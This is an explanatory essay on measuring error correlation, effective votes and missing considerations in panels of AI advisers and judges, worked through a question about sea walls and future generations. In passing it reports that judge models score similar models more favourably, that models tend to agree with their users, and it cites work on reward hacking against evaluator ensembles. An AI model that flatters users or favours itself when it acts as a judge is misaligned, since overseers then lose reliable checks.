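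Kohli also reports 5.79 effective votes for people on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice the models' figures. These numbers probably overstate how independent people's errors are. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers rather than using panels of people who each labelled every item, which removes any dependence caused by two annotators sharing a habit or a misunderstanding. Kohli also treated the human majority's answer as correct, so a mistake made by most people would not count as one. The comparison is reasonable evidence that models' departures from the majority label overlap more than people's do, but the factor of two is uncertain.

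Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings too. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half the annotators chose the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three tasks and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They then replaced the single correct label with the full split of human labels. The 32 models combined estimated that split as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people, depending on the task. By their extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would match at most about four people.

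### What effective votes leave out

A panel with more effective votes can be much less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
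| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. But they made few mistakes, so their double-fault was only about 5%. A user who picked the panel with the most effective votes would have got a slightly worse majority vote.

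Effective votes can also rise while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues kept ten judges' votes fixed but reversed which response counted as correct in some pairs. They chose pairs where the judges most biased by response order had strongly supported the response that became wrong. When they reversed 20% of the answers this way, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the strongest majorities were right, compared with 90% when they reversed the same share of answers to favour features such as length. The average correlation probably fell because many of the other judges were right where the biased group was wrong.

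This test was artificial, but smaller groups of judges do make the same mistakes in ordinary data. Removing one group with correlated errors corrected the majority verdict on 104 of the 319 pairs that the original ten-judge majority got wrong. An analyst should therefore check the correlation between each pair of advisers as well as the average.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges that labelled products for online shops, but the panel outperformed every individual judge.

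### Agreement on right answers and on wrong ones

Some measures of similarity count every agreement, which makes accurate advisers look less varied. Two independent advisers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right on about 90% of questions, while two who are each right half the time will both be right on only 25%. The second pair looks more varied because its members know less. Agreement on a correct answer is not a sign of a shared flaw, because the simplest explanation is that both advisers know the answer.

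Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
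| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for models sharing a developer. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Random choice is a fairly weak baseline because test writers include wrong options that are meant to be tempting, so some of the advisers' agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions themselves. A panel's user would still see that agreement as confirmation. When advisers give different wrong answers, the user can at least see that something needs checking.

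The measure does not reflect how often both advisers are wrong. A pair that shares two mistakes in 1,000 questions can score the same as a pair that shares 200, so a report also needs to include the double-fault rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that uses all the questions but subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

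κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o

The expected agreement, c_exp, is for independent models that are equally accurate and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options:

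c_exp = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If an adviser gives only its final answer, the analyst can assign that answer a probability of 1. A score of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose every question in the earlier example has four options. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the advisers choose the same wrong option on all 12 of their joint mistakes, the observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is 0.54. If they do so on only four of the 12, κ falls to 0.31. The error correlation is 0.5 in both cases because it doesn't distinguish between wrong answers.

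Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's free-text answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Analysts should check answers against an outside source rather than another model, which may share the mistakes the test is meant to find.

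### When a vote beats the best adviser

A practical test of diversity is whether combining advisers gives better answers than using the best one alone. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examines five diversity measures on three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and MuSiQue requires combining facts from several documents. For every possible panel of three models, Kim compared the accuracy of the majority answer with that of the panel's best member.

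| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Panels where the vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain from voting, in percentage points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |
| Correlation of "strict diversity" with low accuracy | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.967 |

In every panel, at least one member was right on some question that the best member got wrong, so every panel had room to improve on its best member. But the two weaker members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one.

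Comparing a panel's vote with its best member is a demanding test because a user may not know in advance which model is best. When Kim's audit picked the best member on half the questions and tested on the other half, voting won more often, in 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of panels, but it still lost or tied in most panels.

Strict diversity is the share of questions that two advisers do not both get right, (b + c + d)/N. It was almost a measure of low accuracy, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since

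strict diversity = 2 × (1 − average accuracy) − double-fault

For the two advisers in the first example, this gives 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. A seller could raise the score by replacing a good adviser with a poor one.

Disagreement had a similar problem, because panels whose members disagreed more tended to contain weaker models and so gained less from voting. Once the audit adjusted for the best member's accuracy and the members' average accuracy, more disagreement went with larger gains on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, but not on MuSiQue. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise reports that, after adjusting for accuracy, panels gained more over their best member when members' errors were less correlated. Diversity scores are therefore most useful for comparing panels whose members are about equally accurate.

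For three advisers, the gain from voting follows exactly from three numbers:

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the best member's accuracy, D is the average double-fault over the three pairs, and F is the share of questions that all three get wrong. The majority is wrong when two or three members are wrong. The three double-faults add up to 3D, which counts a question once if exactly two members get it wrong and three times if all three do. Subtracting 2F removes the extra counts, so the majority's error rate is 3D − 2F. Its accuracy is 1 − 3D + 2F, and its gain over the best member is 1 − 3D + 2F − B.

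| Out of 100 questions | First panel | Second panel | Independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member right (B) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average double-fault (D) | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| All three wrong (F) | 6 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Exactly two wrong | 12 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Majority wrong | 18 | 22 | 10.4 |
| Gain from voting | +2 | −2 | +9.6 |

The last column assumes that all three advisers are 80% accurate. The first two panels differ only in the number of questions that all three members get wrong. The second panel has four more of these, which turns a small gain into a small loss. Each total failure is a net loss despite the plus sign before F, because it also adds to all three double-faults.

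Pairwise figures alone do not determine F. If three advisers are each wrong on 20% of questions and every pair has a double-fault of 8%, then every error correlation is 0.25 and the panel has two effective votes. If all the overlapping mistakes fall on the same questions, F is 8% and the majority is right 92% of the time. If F is 2%, exactly two advisers are wrong on another 18% of questions, so the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

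F, the share of questions that every adviser gets wrong, matters most for a user who can recognize a good answer when any adviser gives one, because no choice among the answers helps if all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that neither voting nor sending each question to one chosen model can be right on more than 1 − F of the questions. With 67 language models, F was 5.2% on mathematics problems, about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. That estimate rests on the 17 problems out of 330 that every model got wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

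Small tests are even less precise. If all three advisers fail on the same six of 100 questions, the 95% interval for F runs from about 2% to 13%, and a two-point gain from voting could easily be luck. Adding advisers does not fix this, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of their simulated comparisons that disappeared when they counted each question once. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items.

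### What can be scored on a moral question

Contested moral questions have no agreed answers, so an analyst can't compute an error correlation for the advisers' verdicts. But moral advice also contains claims and reasoning steps that can be right or wrong.

To check the advisers' factual premises, an analyst could list the facts most likely to affect the advice and look them up in sources outside the panel. For the question about people centuries away, these might include the cost of sea walls and the range of sea-level forecasts. It is worth asking the advisers for these facts directly and also checking the figures in their ordinary advice, since an adviser may give the right figure when asked but rely on a wrong one in an argument. A second adviser is most useful for checking facts if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*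 (2026), replacing a judge with the auditing stage whose errors were least like its own raised accuracy by 10 points, compared with 3 points for the stage whose errors were most similar. The comparison covers only six set-ups.

**Logical consistency.** An analyst can sometimes prove that two advisers share an error without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about each claim in a pair of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The analyst can then prove a shared-error rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%.

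The remaining four pairs are harder to detect. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are consistently wrong, and without an answer key their answers look like correct ones. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Contradictions revealed a smaller share of errors in systems trained to answer both claims consistently.

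In a moral version of the test, researchers could ask an adviser in separate conversations whether it is always wrong to discount the interests of future people, and whether it is sometimes acceptable. An adviser who says yes to both has contradicted itself, whatever the right view is. The questions need the words "always" and "sometimes" because without them both answers could be true in different circumstances. Passing the test shows only that an adviser is consistent, since C (count future people equally with the living) and D (put today's poor first) can each be defended without contradiction.

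**Planted errors.** The analyst can also give every adviser the same briefing with deliberate mistakes in it, such as a cost that is ten times too high, a sum that doesn't add up or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Each mistake serves as a question with a known answer, and an adviser that misses it is marked wrong. The two-by-two table shows which advisers miss the same mistakes.

An adviser may notice an error without acting on it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a similar test of models that evaluate answers about images. The evaluators sometimes mentioned a planted error in their explanations but did not lower the score enough. When testing a moral adviser, the analyst should record whether the adviser points out the wrong cost and whether its recommendation still depends on that cost. Some copies of the briefing should contain only harmless changes, so that an adviser can't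 do well by objecting to everything.

The choice between A and E (let the affected communities decide) is a value judgement, so none of these tests can score it. Using majority opinion as the answer key would make A correct and count any adviser that raised E as mistaken. Panel P, whose ten answers all support A, would then have a perfect record. Comparing the panel with the full split of human opinion, as Li and colleagues did, avoids treating minority views as errors, but it measures how well the panel matches people rather than whether its advice is right.

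The advisers' own answers can't show whether they all make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that judges' scores, and the disagreement between them, cannot reveal an error that all the judges share without an outside reference or further assumptions. A good record of factual accuracy makes the advisers' factual claims more trustworthy, but it is not evidence that they weigh the interests of the living and the unborn correctly, or that they have thought of every consideration that matters.

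## Testing for shared framing and missing considerations

Comparing the advisers' answers with one another won't reveal a question that all of them omit, such as who should decide how much to spend on sea walls. An analyst can look up the right cost of a sea wall if an adviser gets it wrong, but when every adviser omits a question, the answers contain no sentence about it to check.

Statistics computed from the panel's own answers don't help either. Ecologists estimate how complete a sample is from its rarest items, because many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this estimate to language models' factual claims:

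completeness = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that appear once, and f₂ is the number that appear twice. If we treat positions as claims, panel R scores 0.92. Panel P, whose ten answers all support A (pay a lot, within a cap), scores 1. The estimate concerns what the same advisers would add if they kept answering, so a panel whose advisers never give another position gets a perfect score.

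Finding a consideration that the whole panel missed requires something from outside the panel, such as a coding scheme that includes the consideration or answers from people who raised it.

### What a frame contains

Communication researchers have long studied omissions in the news. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text. Frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, make moral judgements and suggest remedies, though a single text need not do all four. For example, American news during the Cold War might define a foreign civil war as the problem, identify communist rebels as the cause, judge their actions to be atheistic aggression, and suggest American support for the other side.

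Entman wrote that "most frames are defined by what they omit as well as include." His example is the U.S. debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News coverage presented two remedies, immediate war or sanctions with war likely later, and reported different facts and arguments for each. Political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for other options, such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so a reader could follow a real dispute without encountering that option. Similarly, a reader could follow the disagreement in Panel R without encountering E (let the affected communities decide).

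Framing can also mean describing the same facts in different words. In an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under the same programme. The experiment didn't test which considerations people leave out, but it suggests that the wording of an analyst's own prompt may affect the answers. "How much should people alive today sacrifice?" already treats the issue as one of quantity, so an analyst should also try a wording such as "How should we settle what to spend on people centuries away?" If E appears only under the second wording, the first was partly responsible for the omission.

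### Coding the answers

To code an answer is to assign its contents to categories by written rules. A coding sheet for this question could use Entman's four functions and add two fields, for whose interests count and who should decide. Here is how a coder might fill it in for one answer on each of three positions, where D is "put today's poor first":

| Field | Answer for A | Answer for D | Answer for E |
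|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | We may pay too little or too much | Future spending neglects present need | Those who pay have no say |
| Cause | Nobody can predict needs in 2400 | Governments overlook the poor | Experts decide by calculation |
| Whose interests count | The living and distant descendants | Today's poor | Communities that bear the cost |
| Values | Prudence, concern for descendants | Relief of suffering | Self-government |
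| Remedy | Generous spending with a cap | Aid to the poor first | A decision by those communities |
| Who should decide | Not raised | Not raised | The communities |

The last row lets the coder count how many answers omit the consideration. If all ten answers have "not raised" there, the panel may share a blind spot. The coder should also record how much each consideration shapes the answer. Entman distinguishes between scattering opposing facts through a story and challenging its frame. An adviser who works through the costs and then adds that local people should of course be consulted has mentioned E's concern but still framed the question around costs.

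Frame categories can come from a ready-made list or from the answers themselves. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) sorts headlines written by language models into 15 general frames, including economics, morality and cultural identity. A general list lets an analyst compare panels across topics, but it may be too coarse for any single topic. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (*Computational frame analysis revisited*, 2025) found frames in American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic that did not fit the usual general lists, so two of the researchers read 100 articles and drew up seven frames from them.

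The researchers also had a language model do the same task. It produced 11 frames, which matched only five of the researchers' seven. Even matching frames could differ in content. The model's "global health cooperation" covered obstacles to health care around the world, while the researchers' "global relations" also included the view that a country should put its own interests first. An analyst who let a model write the coding scheme could therefore lose a position before coding any answers.

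### Checking that coders agree

Other people should be able to apply the scheme and get the same results. According to Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, a fair test requires at least two coders who follow the same written instructions, work separately and code a random sample of the material. The coders should also be the kind of people another team could find.

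The percentage of answers on which coders agree is a poor measure, especially for rare frames. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and each finds the question of authority in five, but they pick the same answer only once. They agree on 92 answers, nearly always because both found nothing. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that Hayes and Krippendorff recommend, compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected if the codes had no connection with the texts, Dₑ:

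α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when their codes are unrelated to the texts. For the two coders, it is about 0.16. Alpha can be calculated for any number of coders, even when some codes are missing.

Agreement between coders has to be close enough to perfect for the purpose at hand, so an alpha clearly above zero is not enough. In a worked example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. That would be enough for a project that required 0.70, but probably not for one that required 0.80. A report on framing should give alpha for each category, because a good average can hide a category that coders can't recognise.

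Frames are hard to code, even for the people who wrote the categories. Kunjar and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a similar measure with the same two reference points.

| Coder | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| The same two people, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on 400 articles | 82% | 0.48 |

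The two people raised their score by discussing their differences between rounds. The second score shows that they could reach a shared reading, but two strangers with the same instructions might do worse. Claude was compared with one of the two people, and its score ranged from 0.95 on racial disparities and the disease's name to 0.42 on preparedness for epidemics.

None of these figures shows that the scheme is complete. Two coders whose sheet has no place for E could agree on every answer.

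### Adding one answer to panel R

Suppose an adviser who supports E replaces one of R's four advisers who support A. The table shows the scores before the replacement, after it, and after it when the coding scheme has no category for E and the coder files the new answer under A.

| | Panel R | One A answer becomes E | The same change, with E filed under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for A, B, C, D, E | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
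| Coverage | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Effective number | 3.60 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| Total variation from the public | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Users of the new panel hear that the question may be about authority, which users of the old panel did not. Coverage and the effective number both rise, but total variation stays the same because the panel was ten percentage points short on E and is now ten points short on A instead. Jensen-Shannon distance, which penalises omissions more heavily, falls from 0.23 to 0.10.

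Without a category for E, all three scores in the table stay the same. The result is even more misleading if the analyst also sorts the public's answers with this faulty scheme. The 10% of people who hold E then count as supporters of A, the reference set has only four positions, and R has full coverage before and after the change. A "none of these" category would have separated out the new answer if the coder had used it.

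### Finding the human answers that models miss

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) introduces a method that needs no categories. It starts from a large collection of human answers and identifies those that no model answer comes close to.

1. They split the human answers at random into two equal halves, a reference set and a comparison set.
2. They computed an embedding for every answer and kept the directions that accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the reference set.
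3. For each reference answer, they measured the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the set. The median of these distances became the radius of a neighbourhood around every reference answer.
4. They counted a reference answer as covered if at least one model answer fell inside its neighbourhood.
5. They did the same with the comparison set in place of an equal number of model answers, to see how much other people would cover. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

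They also measured the in-boundary rate, the share of answers that fall inside at least one neighbourhood. In their example about uses for a rope, a model's "Lasso cattle" covers a person's "Lasso cows and steer", but none of the model's answers is close to "Wear it as a belt".

The team tested five open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. The models listed uses for a rope, named ten words as different from one another as possible, and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction.

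| Task | Answers compared | Coverage by models | Coverage by people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 2,000 | 0.352 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.900 |
| Ten different words | 500 | 0.386 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.930 |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 0.467 | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.899 |

The models' outputs fell within the human range more reliably than people's did, but covered only about half as much of it. The higher temperature raised average coverage on the rope task from 0.21 to 0.50, but the best combination of model and temperature still reached only 0.62 on that task, 0.67 on the word task and 0.55 on fan fiction.

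The shortfall was largest for unusual answers. For these best combinations, coverage across all reference answers was 62% to 75% of the human figure. Among the 30% of reference answers furthest from the typical ones, it was 41% for ropes, 24% for words and 41% for fan fiction.

Pooling the models had limited benefit. When the researchers mixed all ten combinations of model and temperature but kept the number of answers fixed, coverage was 0.56, 0.68 and 0.54. This was well above the average for a single combination on the rope and word tasks, but it beat the best single combination only on the word task, by 0.01. When the researchers kept every answer, the models had ten times as many attempts as the people but still reached only 79% to 89% of human coverage.

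The exact scores depend on the neighbourhood radius. Setting it at the 25th percentile of the distances cut the models' coverage to 21–36% of the human figure, and setting it at the 90th percentile raised coverage to 76–82%. The models' coverage stayed below the human figure at every radius and with two other embedding models, so the gap is more trustworthy than any single coverage figure.

The method is useful for a panel mainly because it produces a readable list of missed answers. In the fan fiction, 89% of the passages that the best model covered named a character from the books, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages more often included characters from outside the series. For the question about people centuries away, an analyst could collect answers from the public and read those that were unlike any adviser's answer. If many of them mentioned consent or local control,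 the analyst would find E without having thought of it beforehand. The analyst would need to compare a ten-member panel with ten people, since any small sample leaves most of a large reference set uncovered.

Creative tasks are only indirect evidence about moral advice. Unusual answers, such as an odd use for a rope, count as successes in those tasks, but a moral view may be rare because it is weak. The human stories were also excerpts from work written for other fans, while the models wrote complete short stories on request, which could account for some of the difference.

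Answers with similar embeddings also don't always make similar points. Two people and two language models checked whether 600 pairs of neighbouring answers were clearly similar. On the rope task, they judged 77% of covered answers clearly similar to the nearest model answer, compared with 23% of uncovered ones. On fan fiction, only 32% of covered pairs clearly described similar events. Opposed views often have similar embeddings, so on a moral question, an answer that attacks E could count as covering one that defends it. The uncovered answers are worth reading for clues, but an analyst can't assume that the panel has dealt fairly with the covered ones.

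### Which values models cite

The most direct evidence on moral questions comes from Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas, along with 51,776 comments giving a verdict and a reason, from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, such as by refusing to pay for a brother's degree. They rewrote the dilemmas to make them harder to recognise, then asked ten models for the same number of verdicts and reasons. They extracted the values cited in the human and model responses, and five annotators refined these into a list of 60.

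| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions that went to autonomy, the top value | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Share that went to the ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |
| Normalised entropy of values, averaged over dilemmas | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, so a checklist of the most common values would have shown almost no difference between them. They differed in the less common values, such as inclusivity, convenience and child welfare, and the difference was largest on the dilemmas that divided people most.

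The researchers also combined all ten models into a council. Its share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average, barely better than the 23 points of the best single model. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap was about 30 points.

The size of the gap in values is uncertain because Reddit commenters are not a cross-section of the public, the prompt asked the models for concise reasons, and a language model extracted the values. The models are also out of date. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the creative tasks, in that the models concentrate on what is common among people and neglect the rest.

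Advisers can share a narrow set of values and still reach different verdicts. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a study that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 116 short moral scenarios and finds that models from different companies give different weights to care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each company's larger models differed more from the American public than its smaller ones did. A profile of these weights can show that two advisers weigh liberty differently, but not whether either one's advice raised the question of who should decide.

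An early study suggests that persona labels can also vary more than the values behind them. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of people. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave the same answer nearly every time. The model's answers showed right-leaning moral foundations whether it identified itself as liberal or conservative. This result comes from one old model, but it is a reason to code what personas argue as well as how they describe themselves.

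Work on factual claims is more encouraging. Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims that implied one another. The effective number of distinct claims had generally risen over three years. But every system produced less varied claims than the first 40 pages of a web search, and larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Giving models search results increased the variety, though more for some countries than for others. On topics specific to one country, the models' own knowledge reflected English sources more than local ones. AI advisers that draw on the same English sources could easily leave out the same local facts.

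### Whether the advisers know what they left out

An adviser may omit a consideration that it would have listed if asked. Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* using MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should include. The models first answered the dilemmas as usual, then wrote their own list of the points a good analysis should include for each of 100 dilemmas. A language model judged how much of the philosophers' lists the models' answers and lists each covered.

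| Model | Ordinary answer | List of points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

The models could therefore have supplied much of what their ordinary answers left out. However, a small, old model did better than Gemini at writing lists, which is suspicious. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models know a good deal about morality, but the judge may also have accepted vague points too readily.

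On 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to have the most unique content, 11 models' lists contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lacked, and the philosophers' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. These totals add up each model's omissions separately, so a point that all 11 models missed counts 11 times. The totals therefore don't show how many points a panel of all 11 would have missed. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned how to reason about the problem or present it, such as framing it in a balanced way or suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar concede that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The two sides were about even on consequences, but the philosophers more often raised effects on institutions and the public.

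An analyst can use the same idea to find out what kind of omission a panel has.

1. Ask the ordinary question and code the answers.
2. In a new conversation, ask each adviser for every consideration that bears on the question.
3. In another conversation, describe the missing consideration and ask whether it should change the advice.

If consideration E appears at the second step, the advisers can raise it but usually don't, and a better prompt may be enough. If it appears only at the third step, the user has to supply it. Agreement at the third step is weak evidence because models tend to go along with their users, so the analyst should also suggest an irrelevant consideration and check that the advisers reject it.

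### Building a better list

The surest protection is to have people list considerations before they see any AI answers. Two groups working separately are better than one, because the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many considerations both missed. If one group lists 12 considerations, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. The combined list has 14, which suggests that about one is missing. This assumes that the groups worked independently and that every consideration was equally easy to think of. In practice, both groups will think of the obvious ones, so the estimate is usually too low. If both groups consulted the same chatbot, their lists could match perfectly and still omit E.

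People affected by a decision should help write the lists. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models and people allocate organs, warns that models may reflect their training or their developers' assumptions rather than the values of affected communities. It recommends stating whose values a system represents and how its developers collected them. Research on coverage has hardly begun to focus on affected communities. Wu and Bodhwani counted four studies of Overton pluralism, all of which used a general population rather than a particular country or subgroup.

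For the example question, the analyst could ask people on a flood plain, taxpayers who would fund the sea walls, and scholars who reject cost-benefit analysis. But members of a community disagree with one another, and the person who speaks for them may not be typical. Experts from one discipline may also share a frame, so it helps to recruit some known for disputing how their colleagues pose the question.

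Once the list exists, the analyst can give it to the advisers. Russo and colleagues drew sets of values from the ones people had cited on each topic and told the models to reason from them. The ten values the models cited most fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%, and the average gap between models' and people's verdicts fell from 22 points to 8. Some of this improvement is circular, because the values came from the same comments the models were judged against. The method also can't supply a value that is missing from the list of 60.

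### Checking automated coders

A language model that codes the answers may overlook the same considerations that the advisers overlook. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that general-purpose models missed much of the moral content in texts, especially appeals to loyalty and sanctity. Classifiers trained for the task did better, and changing the prompt brought only small and inconsistent gains. If a model that misses a consideration also codes the human answers, that consideration can be lost from the reference set as well as from the panel's coded answers.

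A model that revises a test can also weaken it. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite any of the philosophers' points that it judged too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models altered 44% of the points, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original points were too strict, for instance because they combined two requirements. But rewriting can also remove the specific detail that the advisers missed, so a person should compare the old and new versions before accepting the higher score.

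To test a coder, the analyst can have people write ten answers that support E in varied language and mix them, unmarked, with the panel's answers. A coder that finds six of the ten would have a 40% chance of missing the only E answer in a real panel. People should also read a random sample of the answers in which the coder found nothing new. If they read 30 and find no missed consideration, as many as one in ten of the remaining answers could contain one.

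## Choosing between repeated samples, personas and separate models

Suppose a user can collect 20 answers to the question about people centuries away. One model could answer 20 times, the same model could answer as 20 different people, or five models could answer four times each. Any of these panels might miss E (let the affected communities decide). To choose between them, the user needs to know how much variety comes from asking the same member repeatedly and how much comes from having different members.

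### Within-member, between-member and pooled diversity

Let a panel's diversity be the average distance between two answers drawn at random. Suppose k members answer equally often. W is the average distance between two answers from the same member, and B is the average distance between answers from two different members. The two answers come from the same member with probability 1/k, so

pooled diversity = W/k + (1 − 1/k)B = W + (1 − 1/k)(B − W)

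In the last expression, W is the within-member part and the rest is the between-member part. If members differ from one another no more than each differs from itself, B equals W and the between-member part is zero.

The ten hedgers and ten partisans from the earlier comparison with public opinion show why the split matters. Each hedger answers yes 60% of the time, while six partisans always answer yes and four always answer no. If the distance between two different answers is 1, the two panels have the same pooled diversity.

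| | Ten hedgers | Ten partisans |
|---|---|---|
| Within-member part | 0.48 | 0 |
| Between-member part | 0 | 0.48 |
| Pooled diversity | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A user who asked one member ten times instead of consulting the whole panel would therefore lose nothing with the hedgers, but would miss a whole side of the argument with the partisans.

Members may also contribute unequal numbers of answers. If a share x comes from one source and the rest from another, the pooled diversity is

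(1 − x)²D₁ + x²D₂ + 2x(1 − x)D₁₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the diversities of the two sources and D₁₂ is the average distance between them. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, use this formula to calculate how varied a group's work becomes as more of its members write with an AI. Because the last term is largest when the sources contribute equally, a mixture can be more varied than either source alone. In several of their experiments, the work was most varied when only part of the group used the AI.

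Small samples can create a between-member part where none exists. Suppose each hedger answers only twice, and the analyst includes pairs that match an answer with itself. The within-member part will then average 0.24 and the between-member part about 0.22, although the hedgers are identical. Leaving out those self-pairs removes the error. If each member answers only once, the analyst cannot estimate W.

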